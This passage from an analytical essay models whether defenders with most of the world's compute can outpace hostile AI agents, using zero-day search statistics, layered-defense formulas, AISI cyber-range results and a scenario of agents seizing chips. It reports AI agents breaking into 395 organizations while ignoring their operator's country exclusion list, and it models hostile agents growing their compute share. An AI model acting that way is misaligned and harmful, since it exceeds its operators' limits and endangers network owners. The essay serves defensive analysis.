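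Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are a hundred times harder to find than the others, and that the defender works ten times as hard as the attacker. The easy flaws bring the attacker's stock to a first peak of about 32, near the same place as before. The stock then drops to about one, but it climbs again as both sides begin to find the hard flaws, reaching about 3.5 when *x* is about 9.5. It does not fall below one for good until *x* is about 33, compared with 0.6 when all the flaws were equally hard.

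Uneven difficulty therefore lowers the first peak a little but makes the danger last much longer. Both sides find the easy flaws early, which helps the defender, but a long tail of hard ones remains. A period when searches find very little is weak evidence that no flaws are left, because a better model may soon find harder ones.

New code keeps the attacker's stock of zero-days from reaching zero. Suppose developers add *b* flaws a month, and each remaining flaw is found by the attacker at a monthly rate *a* and by the defenders at a monthly rate *d*. The number of flaws that neither side knows settles at *b*/(*a* + *d*), and the number that only the attacker knows, its zero-days, settles at *ab*/(*d*(*a* + *d*)). With 20 new flaws a month, *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, the attacker holds 1.8 zero-days on average. If the defenders find flaws only as fast as the attacker does, so that *d* is also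 0.1, the attacker holds 100.

If both sides search twice as fast, these figures halve, so in the long run faster searching still favors defense. A flood of new code favors attackers, since ten times as many new flaws would mean ten times as many zero-days. But defenders have one advantage, because they can search a change before releasing it. Three units of effort before release would remove 95% of the new flaws, leaving one a month instead of 20. Buterin relies on this check before each release in his reply to *AI 2027*.

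Repairs matter as much as searching. If defenders fix only 95% of the flaws they find, an attacker who searches thoroughly can still exploit about 50 of the original 1,000, and the defenders can't reduce that number by searching more. The patch gap makes this worse.

### What AI searches found in 2026

The most detailed public account of an AI search for software flaws is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Engineers ran many copies of a model in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to a particular file. They told each copy that its part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The model could run its own tests, so it could discard suspected bugs that it couldn't reproduce. The engineers then removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was, and wrote and shipped the fixes.

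In 2025, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. In April 2026 it shipped 423. Of these, 271 were for bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outside researchers reported another 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally among bugs that Mythos found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models in the same system, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. AI searches therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four fifths.

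One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. People had been testing Firefox throughout that time, so they must have missed a good part of the pool. Firefox in 2025 seems to be on the left side of the curve, where the attacker and the defender seldom find the same bugs.

How much the April total reduced the danger depends on how severe the bugs were. In a later breakdown, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek had noted in April that the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude, and inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor, but Mozilla explained that it had grouped most internally discovered bugs under a few entries. Mozilla assigns a high rating based on symptoms such as memory errors, without building an exploit, so the rating doesn't show that an attack would work. An attacker also usually needs several bugs to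 get through the browser's layers of defense.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialized security model, later found 81 previously unknown high-severity Firefox flaws. These results allow a rough estimate of how many remain. If Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber searched the same pool equally thoroughly, finding 180 flaws and then 81 more would mean that each search caught 55% of the flaws present when it began. The pool would have started with about 327 high-severity flaws, and about 66 would remain.

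The passes were not equally thorough, and Mozilla kept searching, fixing bugs and adding code between them, so the Firefox record doesn't yet show whether almost no flaws remain or many do. If GPT-6 Cyber caught 90% of the flaws left when it searched, only 9 remain, but if it caught 20%, more than 300 do.

Counts of fixes per release don't reliably show whether software is becoming more secure either. Firefox 159, released in October, had 167 security fixes (TecStudio, *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, 2026). That is fewer than in April, but Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release covers less time (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Mozilla also began publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of published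 vulnerabilities are an unreliable measure of security.

Mozilla argues that zero-days in well-structured software will eventually run out because defenders will find them first, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in the clarification quoted by SecurityWeek that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that remains true of stronger models, *N* is fixed and defenders can work through it. But if each generation of models finds kinds of flaws that the previous one could not recognize, *N* grows and defenders have to start again. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

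### The price of a search

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system of agents that looked for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many of the world's servers run. The agents also tested whether an attacker could exploit the flaws, and wrote patches. One run confirmed 948 flaws that let a program with limited rights take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. To use one of these flaws, an attacker would first need another way to run a program on the machine.

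The majority can easily afford such searches. A 1% defensive share, about $5.3 billion a year, would pay for more than 4,000 runs of this size. But an attacker with an equally good model could have made the same search for the same price, which is less than a thousandth of what thieves took from Bybit. Defenders cannot rely on the search being too expensive for attackers with good models, so they have to search first.

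The number of flaws an AI can exploit depends as much on the quality of the model as on the number of chips. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and exploited 948 of them, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working exploits for 166 in the same setup. If those 1,724 flaws were the whole pool and all equally hard to exploit, the older model's result would correspond to an effort of 0.10 and the newer one's to 0.80. Using the better model would then be equivalent to having about eight times as much compute, which falls within the previous section's range of 3.3 to 40 for the defenders' lead. But the older model would probably have failed to exploit many of these flaws however long it ran.

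Anthropic found an even larger jump in a narrower test. Its Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in one part of Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Defenders benefit from these jumps if they get the better model first. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks by six to seven months. If defenders use that lead to put three units of effort into a program, they find 95% of the flaws that the model can reach. When attackers later get a model of the same quality, only one in twenty of the flaws it can reach will remain, as long as defenders have fixed everything they found and users have installed the fixes. This may be the best case for a compute majority in vulnerability search, since defenders need both early access and enough compute to search thoroughly.

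It is less certain that defenders can repair that many flaws. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would start filtering them out. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar problem in 2026. AI models produce many false positives, which add to the backlogs of already overwhelmed maintainers, so engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed every issue by hand before submitting it. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's Firefox effort, and few open-source projects have that many people available.

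For Linux, InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to the developers along with proposed fixes, about a third of the number of flaws it had exploited. Until maintainers fix a flaw, finding it does not stop an attacker who has found it too. AI can also write patches, and this limit should ease as maintainers come to trust them.

### How often separate searches find the same flaw

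Attackers don't publish their stocks of zero-days, so nobody can directly measure how many of those flaws defenders have missed. The overlap between two searches gives an indirect estimate. If all flaws are equally hard to find and the searches are independent, the share of one searcher's flaws that the other had already found should equal the share of all flaws that the other has found. For example, if defenders already know a third of the attacker's flaws, they have found about a third of all flaws.

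For many years, the evidence suggested that attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker was unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender finds, so defenders' searching would barely reduce the attacker's supply. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call the most sophisticated analysis at the time, supported his view, though not conclusively. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stockpile in a year. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records to estimate yearly rediscovery at 15% to 20%. Even at 20%, the defenders' effort in the model would be only about 0.2. The attacker's stock peaks when that effort is between 0.7 and 1, so under either estimate, more searching by both sides would have helped attackers.

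Those studies describe searching by people and the tools of the time. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent for 2026, reporting that people were already publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws. In Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 new issues and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than anyone had reported, so known issues made up 27% of the 111. This is a cruder measure, because it omits any known issue that the model found but did not show to be more serious.

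A third corresponds to a defensive effort of about 0.4, which is higher than the 2017 estimates but still short of the peak. If the Linux figure represents the whole pool, the kernel's defenders were well short of the peak before OpenAI's run, and the run may have carried them past it if maintainers fix what it found. Their true position was probably somewhat worse than the figure suggests, because separate searches tend to find the same easy flaws, so overlap exaggerates how much of the pool someone has covered. Public discussion of a flaw also doesn't mean that anyone has fixed it.

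AI may make attackers more likely to find the same flaws as defenders, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might make more similar discoveries than people working in their own ways, and in their model, correlated discoveries favor the defender. If an attacker uses the same AI model as Mozilla with similar instructions, Mozilla should already have fixed many of the bugs the attacker finds. An attacker who knows this has a reason to use a different model or different instructions. A different model can still find many flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did when it found 81 that months of searching with Anthropic's models had missed.

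### Software that nobody searches

Firefox and the Linux kernel are among the most closely examined programs. Critics can object that an attacker doesn't need to compete with defenders to find flaws in them. Organizations also run old accounting systems, device software from companies that no longer exist, and programs that one employee wrote for one factory. Defenders have to divide their effort among all of these, while an attacker can pick one.

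Suppose defenders have 100 times the attacker's compute and spread it evenly over 10,000 programs. Each program then gets 0.01 units of defensive compute for every unit the attacker has. An attacker who concentrates on one program has 100 times as much compute there as the defenders. If the number of programs keeps growing, multiplying both sides' compute by ten mainly helps the attacker, because the two sides will hardly ever search the same place and the defenders will never reach the point where few flaws are left to find.

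Defenders should concentrate on widely used software. A flaw in Linux exists on every machine that runs the affected code, and one fix can protect all of them. At $1,280 per flaw, finding one in software with a million users costs about a tenth of a cent per user. Attackers also gain more from flaws in popular software, so both sides have reason to search it, but defenders are better able to pay for a complete search. If the defenders succeed, attackers have to move to less popular programs, where each flaw gives them fewer victims.

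Finding flaws first works well against criminals who want as many victims as possible. It works less well for a rare program that runs something important, such as a water plant. The plant's owner may be the only defender who cares about that program, and may have neither a security team nor access to the best model. Keeping the source code secret gives limited protection. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test on web applications whose source code it couldn't see, according to InternetUA.

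Defenders with a majority of compute could search such owners' software for them, if the owners allowed it. The cost would depend on how much rare software is important enough to protect. In the model, keeping a thorough attacker's stock of flaws below one takes 2.3 units of effort for a program with 10 serious flaws and 6.9 for a program with 1,000. The smaller program needs about a third as much searching, but far more per flaw, and someone has to repeat the work for every program. If a search cost $10,000, a 1% defensive share would pay for about half a million searches a year.

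Defenders can also reduce the number of places that need searching. Firefox's engineers had received several reports of attacks that escaped the browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page can do, by altering shared objects in its privileged code. They froze those objects by default instead of fixing the reported bugs one by one. In the logs of the 2026 search, the models tried this route many times and failed. This is Anderson's second way out, a single change that removes many bugs at once. In the model it shrinks *N*, so the attacker's expected stock falls at every level of effort, including the low levels where searching harder would barely have helped.

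## Stopping many independent intrusion attempts with layered defenses

Even a program thoroughly searched for vulnerabilities may contain a zero-day, and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need one. Organizations therefore practice defense in depth, placing several separate defenses in sequence so that an intruder must get past all of them. A company might combine passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, restricted permissions and monitoring for unusual activity.

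Most automated attacks today gain little from more attempts. A worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and every copy tries the same technique, so a target that stops one usually stops them all. AI agents could make each attempt different. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how much defense it would take to stop very large numbers of such attempts.

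### When every defense has to fail

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the simplest strategy a blockade. Suppose a network has *n* defenses and each fails to stop a given attempt with probability *p*. If they fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

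When *L* is small, it is roughly *Np*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fixed risk *L*, a network can therefore withstand about *L*/*p*<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, which grows exponentially with the number of defenses. In Lohn's main example, the defenses are weak, each failing 43% of the time, and the acceptable risk of a breach is 0.1%.

| Defenses | Attempts they withstand |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 315 |
| 20 | 21,000 |
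| 25 | 1.5 million |
| 30 | 99 million |

Each added defense lets the network withstand 2.3 times as many attempts, so about three more defenses offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Defenders can also strengthen the defenses they have. Ten defenses would withstand a million attempts if each defense failed 13% of the time.

Hostile agents with more compute can make more attempts, which layered defenses handle well. A better hacking model is a bigger problem because it raises the failure rate *p*, possibly for every defense at once. If *p* rises from 43% to 50% for each of 25 defenses, they withstand about 34,000 attempts instead of 1.5 million. At a failure rate of 90%, defenders would need almost 200 defenses to withstand a million.

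### When defenses only buy time

In a delay strategy, no single defense has to hold. Each takes the attacker a time *τ* to overcome, while defenders detect and remove intruders at a constant rate *λ*. An attacker gets past one defense undetected with probability *e*<sup>−*λτ*</sup>, which takes the place of *p* in the blockade formula:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *e*<sup>−*λτn*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The product *λτ* is the time needed to overcome a defense divided by the average time to detection. If the two times are equal, 21 defenses keep the risk that any of a million attempts succeeds below 0.1%, and 35 defenses do the same for a trillion attempts.

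If AI makes both sides a thousand times faster, *λτ* stays the same. Attackers can make a thousand times as many attempts a year, but seven more defenses offset that. A change in relative speed matters much more. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, about 28 in a million attempts get past the 21 defenses, and defenders need 42 to restore the old level of safety.

Lohn does not predict which side AI will speed up more. Attackers already automate network scans, and AI won't make a hard drive encrypt faster or a person open a phishing email sooner. Defenders can slow some steps by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins.

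### Attackers that learn

Lohn also considers attackers that learn from their failures. Each attacker keeps trying a defense until it breaks through, and that defense then stays broken for that attacker. In the extreme case, an attacker needs only one probe to learn how to beat a defense, so it gets through *n* defenses in 2*n* attempts. Layers then help mainly by giving defenders chances to detect the attacker. When defenders catch an attacker, they remove it and repair everything it broke.

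In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses. Breaking a defense takes 20 attempts on average, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%.

That figure treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones decide the outcome. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the defense. If it fails, defenders have a 5% chance of detecting it. With *d* as the chance of detecting a failed attempt, the attacker breaks the defense before being caught with probability

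*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475) ≈ 0.51.

An attacker's chance of getting past each defense is therefore close to 50%, and the chance of getting past all 15 is about 1 in 22,000. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers can be expected to succeed, so the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. Defenders need 22 defenses to bring that chance below 5%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Each extra defense halves the number of attackers who get through, so defenders can offset a doubling of attackers with about one more layer. With 15 defenses, doubling the detection rate from 5% to 10% cuts the risk from 99% to about 1%. Doubling the number of defenses instead cuts it to about 0.02%.

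### Shared faults and shared knowledge

These results depend on defenses failing independently. If one attempt in a million takes over the account of an administrator who controls every defense, a million attempts have a 63% chance of causing a breach, whether the network has 25 defenses or 250.

Attempts may not be independent either, which would help defenders. If the agents are copies of one model with similar instructions, a million attempts might include only a thousand different approaches. Defenders would then need only 17 of Lohn's weak defenses instead of 25.

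But copies of one model can also share what they have learned. Lohn leaves information sharing out of his model because attackers would worry that defenders might listen in and repair the broken defenses. That is plausible for rival gangs but less so for copies working toward one goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did exchange messages.

If attackers share everything they learn and defenders make no repairs, the 15 defenses in Lohn's example fall after about 300 attempts in total. Defenders detect about 14 agents, but the others keep what those agents learned. Doubling the number of defenses only doubles the attackers' work, so defenders lose their exponential advantage.

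Fast repairs can restore it. Defenders learn from each detection which defenses have failed, and a single repair shuts out every attacker relying on the same weakness. Lohn's model doesn't count that second benefit. Resetting a password is quick, but closing a zero-day takes longer.

Adding layers also makes systems harder to use. If each defense wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, 25 of them block about 22%. To keep the total at 5%, each defense could wrongly block only about 0.2%. A compute majority could help. Sensitive monitoring produces many false alarms, and if AI can check them, defenders can choose stricter settings without overwhelming their staff.

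Many targets have few layers. Lohn notes that a web service open to the internet may have little more than a traffic filter and checks on what users type. Two defenses that each fail 43% of the time let 18% of attempts through, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

### What attacks on simulated networks cost

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI agents attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

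AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Neither range had active defenders, and agents started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The results are therefore most relevant to small, poorly defended organizations.

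AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route in. Agents start on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the first results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

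| Range | Model | Attempts solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
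| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy lacked some protections that a well-defended network would have. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range ran automated endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines, but that no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the systems lacked patches released from September onward. AISI disabled the models' own safeguards for the test, so the costs apply to an attacker who can remove or evade those safeguards.

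A misconfigured router also made the task easier. It let the agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so one fault defeated several layers of defense.

The Zero Energy results are consistent with Lohn's model. If nobody detects and removes intruders, *d* is zero in the formula for attackers that learn, and the chance of getting past each defense is 1, however hard it is to break. An attacker able to solve each step eventually gets through, and the range measures how long that takes and what it costs.

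There is less evidence on whether the newest models can avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. So newer models have become better at breaking in but not much better at avoiding detection, which makes monitoring more valuable relative to barriers.

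Attackers may soon be able to download a model this capable. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four or five months earlier. Epoch AI later estimated the lag at six to seven months. If the lag is similar for attacks on whole networks, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards.

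### The cost of defending everything

Even with layered defenses, defenders must cover everything while an attacker can pick one target, a problem that rarely searched software also poses. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the rising cost of running the best models could make this imbalance worse.

Most automated security tools have needed little computation, so defenders could afford to use them widely. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and services to protect. Checking them all with a tool that costs one cent per check costs $100. If each check needs a frontier model and costs $168, like the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, the total is about $1.7 million. An attacker can check just one of them for $168. The company spends 10,000 times as much as the attacker in both cases, but at the higher price it may no longer be able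 to afford full coverage.

The evidence on whether costs are rising is mixed. AISI found that many earlier models plateaued quickly when given more tokens, whereas recent ones can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. This supports CNAS's argument, because an attacker can concentrate a large budget on one valuable target. However, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra, and the cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling quickly.

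A compute majority could also pay for defense collectively. With a 1% share for defense, about $5.3 billion a year, it could buy more than 31 million runs at $168 each. Defenders could use cheaper models for routine checks and save the expensive ones for suspicious cases. CNAS's argument therefore applies much more strongly to organizations that defend themselves alone than to a majority that pools its resources.

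CNAS also argues that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders can. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers has failed, but an attacker may not mind if its own agent makes the same mistake. The risk of such errors limits how much freedom owners will give defensive agents, even if the owners have plenty of compute.

Attack and defense differ in more than their costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier writers for each side having the advantage.

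| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They determine the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can be resilient | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can provision local resources | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense requires reliability |
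| Attack takes time | Defense has more bureaucracy |
| Offense risks escalation | Defense has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defense has systemic vulnerabilities |

Two familiar slogans on these lists say that attackers must penetrate every defense and that they need only one success. Both are true, and in the blockade formula the exponent *n* reflects the first and the exponent *N* the second. With enough independent layers, the difficulty of penetrating every defense outweighs the advantage of needing only one success.

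Extra compute helps defenders observe their networks and add local resources, but it doesn't remove bureaucracy or stop attackers from choosing the time and place of an attack. Having more defenders than attackers, which is close to the compute-majority argument, is one of eighteen considerations in Lohn's analysis. Lohn concluded that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. He also noted that estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, so a single exchange ratio for all of cyberspace would mean little.

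### Exchange ratios for strong and weak networks

AISI's tests did not include defenders who respond, but Lohn's delay formula gives a rough idea of how much protection they would add. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost about $10 an hour, and the fastest took 5.3 hours. If defenders take *m* hours on average to find and expel an intruder, a 5.3-hour run finishes before being expelled with probability *e*<sup>−5.3/*m*</sup>. Suppose one run in twelve is that fast, as in AISI's test, ignoring the slower ones, which are less likely to finish, and that an AI agent watches the network all year at the same hourly rate, for about $88,000.

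The table's last column gives the exchange ratio for limiting the attacker to about one break-in a year, calculated as that $88,000 divided by the attacker's average cost per break-in.

| Average time to expel an intruder | Intrusions per break-in | Attacker's cost per break-in | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 170 | $3,400 | 26 |
| 1 hour | 2,400 | $24,000 | 3.6 |
| 30 minutes | 480,000 | $2.4 million | 0.04 |

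The ratio drops below 1 when defenders expel intruders within about 45 minutes. Nobody has shown that a $10-an-hour agent can do this, and the table leaves out the cost of handling false alarms. An attacker might also work faster by running several agents in parallel, or move slowly to avoid alerts. But it would need a new way in after every expulsion, and a company that had expelled a hundred intruders would presumably have changed its defenses.

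A 1% defensive share would support about 60,000 of these monitoring agents. Defenders would then be spending 3.5 times as much as an attacker who spent the $1.5 billion from the Bybit theft on such intrusions. That advantage could be enough for networks with independent layers and a very fast response. The attacker could expect about five break-ins a year if detection took 20 minutes, and about 600 if it took half an hour. If detection took two hours, the attacker could expect more than 400,000, or several for every monitored network.

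Attacking a network that nobody monitors can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network cost $168, and that network was better protected than many real ones. Defenders can test a weak network for a similar price before attackers reach it. AISI used a model to find a five-step route to other users' data in its own cloud systems for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

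If there are 10 million poorly defended networks, testing each once a year for $168 would cost defenders about $1.7 billion, or roughly a third of a 1% defensive share. The exchange ratio is about 1,700 against a gang that spends $1 million a year and a little over 1 against the Bybit-sized attacker. The ratio falls as the attacker grows, as it did for software flaws.

Those ratios assume that owners permit the tests and fix what they reveal, which recent attacks give reason to doubt. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. If an owner neither fixes such weaknesses nor lets anyone else do so, no amount of defensive compute elsewhere can stop the attack, so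 the exchange ratio for that network has no finite value.

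## How much a surprise attack gains before defenders respond

Hostile agents can choose when to attack, and defenders then need time to notice the attack, work out who is behind it, agree on a response and carry it out. If the agents take over more hardware during that time, defenders face a larger opponent. The fourth premise of the compute-majority argument, that defenders act in time, therefore depends on how fast the agents gain hardware as well as how fast defenders respond.

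### Growing from 0.01% to 10% in five days

Suppose hostile agents begin with 0.01% of the world's compute, or 3,000 of 30 million chips, and double their share every 12 hours. After two days they hold 0.16%, or 48,000 chips. After five days they hold about 10%, or 3 million chips.

If the majority uses 1% of its compute for security, defenders who respond after two days have about six times as much compute as the agents, but those who respond after five days have less than a tenth as much.

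Let *h* be the agents' starting share and *w* the time they take to double it. With a defensive share *s* and an exchange ratio *e*, the agents outgrow the defenders after a time

*T* = *w* × log<sub>2</sub>(*s* / (*eh*)).

The table gives this deadline for the example. The exchange ratios of 3.6 and 26 are the earlier estimates for networks that take one or two hours on average to expel an intruder.

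| Defensive share | Deadline, *e* = 1 | Deadline, *e* = 3.6 | Deadline, *e* = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 hours | 18 hours | Already too late |
| 1% | 80 hours | 58 hours | 23 hours |
| 10% | 120 hours | 97 hours | 63 hours |

Ten times as much defensive compute adds only 40 hours to each deadline in the table. Slowing the agents' growth helps more. If they double once a day instead of every 12 hours, every deadline doubles. At a 1% share and an exchange ratio of 1, that adds 80 hours, as much as multiplying defensive compute by 100 would.

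The 12-hour doubling time is an assumption, since nobody has watched AI agents take over chips at that rate. The best evidence on how fast hostile software can spread comes from worms.

### How fast worms have spread

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modeled a worm that attacks internet addresses at random. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable machines it has infected, and *K* the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Then

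*da*/*dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

Growth is nearly exponential at first. It slows as more of the worm's attempts land on machines that it already controls.

The equation fitted the spread of the Code Red worm in July 2001 with *K* at about 1.8 per hour, which implies that the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. A later estimate is 37 minutes. When Code Red resumed spreading on August 1, *K* had dropped to 0.7. A worm finds victims more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable, so Staniford and his co-authors inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days.

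They also worked out that an attacker could spread a worm faster by listing likely victims in advance, because a worm otherwise spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that started with such a list and avoided repeating its searches infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They estimated that a "flash worm", which starts with a list of almost every vulnerable server, would need less than 30 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) found that a worm could spread much faster than that, reaching 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds in simulation.

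The Slammer worm began spreading through Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. It fit in a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

| Worm | Speed | Machines infected |
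|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | More than 359,000 |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes |
| Worm with a list of 10,000 targets, simulated | About 15 minutes in total | Nearly all of 300,000 |
| Flash worm, simulated | About half a second in total | 950,000 of 1 million |

Slammer disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call center through its traffic alone, since it carried no destructive instructions. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth, and it soon ran out of vulnerable machines. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the blocking did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible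 machine was already infected. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

Moore and his co-authors concluded that defenses against such worms must be automatic. A compute majority could run automatic defenses, but owners would have to install them before the attack.

### What would slow AI agents down

AI agents can gain access to other people's machines almost as fast as a worm. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise tracked. On August 31, 2026, one operator directed a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds.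 The total reached 395 organizations in 48 countries. The agents ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid.

Taking over AI chips is harder. A print server adds almost nothing to an attacker's compute, and a large model is far bigger than a worm. The 10-terabyte model from the earlier example takes nearly three hours to copy at a gigabyte per second, and about 46 days over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection. Agents can avoid copying the model by leaving it on a few servers and controlling other machines remotely. This lets them gain access quickly but adds very little compute.

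Chips are also scarce. At $2 an hour each, the first 3,000 chips in the example would cost $144,000 a day, which a criminal gang could pay. But to go from 5% to 10% of the world's compute, the agents would have to find 1.5 million more chips in 12 hours. They could not rent nearly that many, so they would have to hijack data centers already in use. Growth would probably slow well before the agents reached 10%.

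Hijacking is easy to notice because customers complain when their jobs stop. In the example, the number of agents shrinks if defenders take back each chip within 17 hours on average (the 12-hour doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If defenders take 35 hours, the number of agents still grows but doubles only once a day. Defenders can gain time without catching every agent quickly, as long as they catch agents at a steady rate from the beginning.

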